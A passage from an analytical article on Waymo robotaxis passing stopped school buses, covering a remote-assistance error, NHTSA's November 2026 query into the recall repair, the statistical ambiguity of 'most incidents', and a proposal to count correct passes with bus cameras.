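The software had stopped the car and sent a good question to a remote assistant, but the assistant answered incorrectly. This failed Koopman's fourth condition for remote assistance, that the person has to be right. Better recognition of the lights might have made the question unnecessary, so the December recordings could still help. The November repair could not have prevented this violation, though a simple count would include it with the others.

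On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the repair was complete, so it will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. NHTSA is using the query to request evidence and has not concluded that the repair failed.

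"Most" is also hard to interpret without the numbers. The repair was completed 8 weeks after the first known event, and the query came 50 weeks after that, or about 40 without the summer holiday. If NHTSA's count covers all of that time and 51% of the incidents came after the repair, the weekly rate fell by about 80%. If 95% did, it almost quadrupled. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, NHTSA treats the total as confidential, so outsiders can't tell which figure is closer to the true share.

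As with the closed freeway lanes, even the full count would leave out the cars that behaved correctly. The cameras already on the district's buses could record them. If BusPatrol also counted every Waymo car that met a stopped bus, the district could calculate the share that drove past, compare it with the share for human drivers, and repeat the calculation after each software update.
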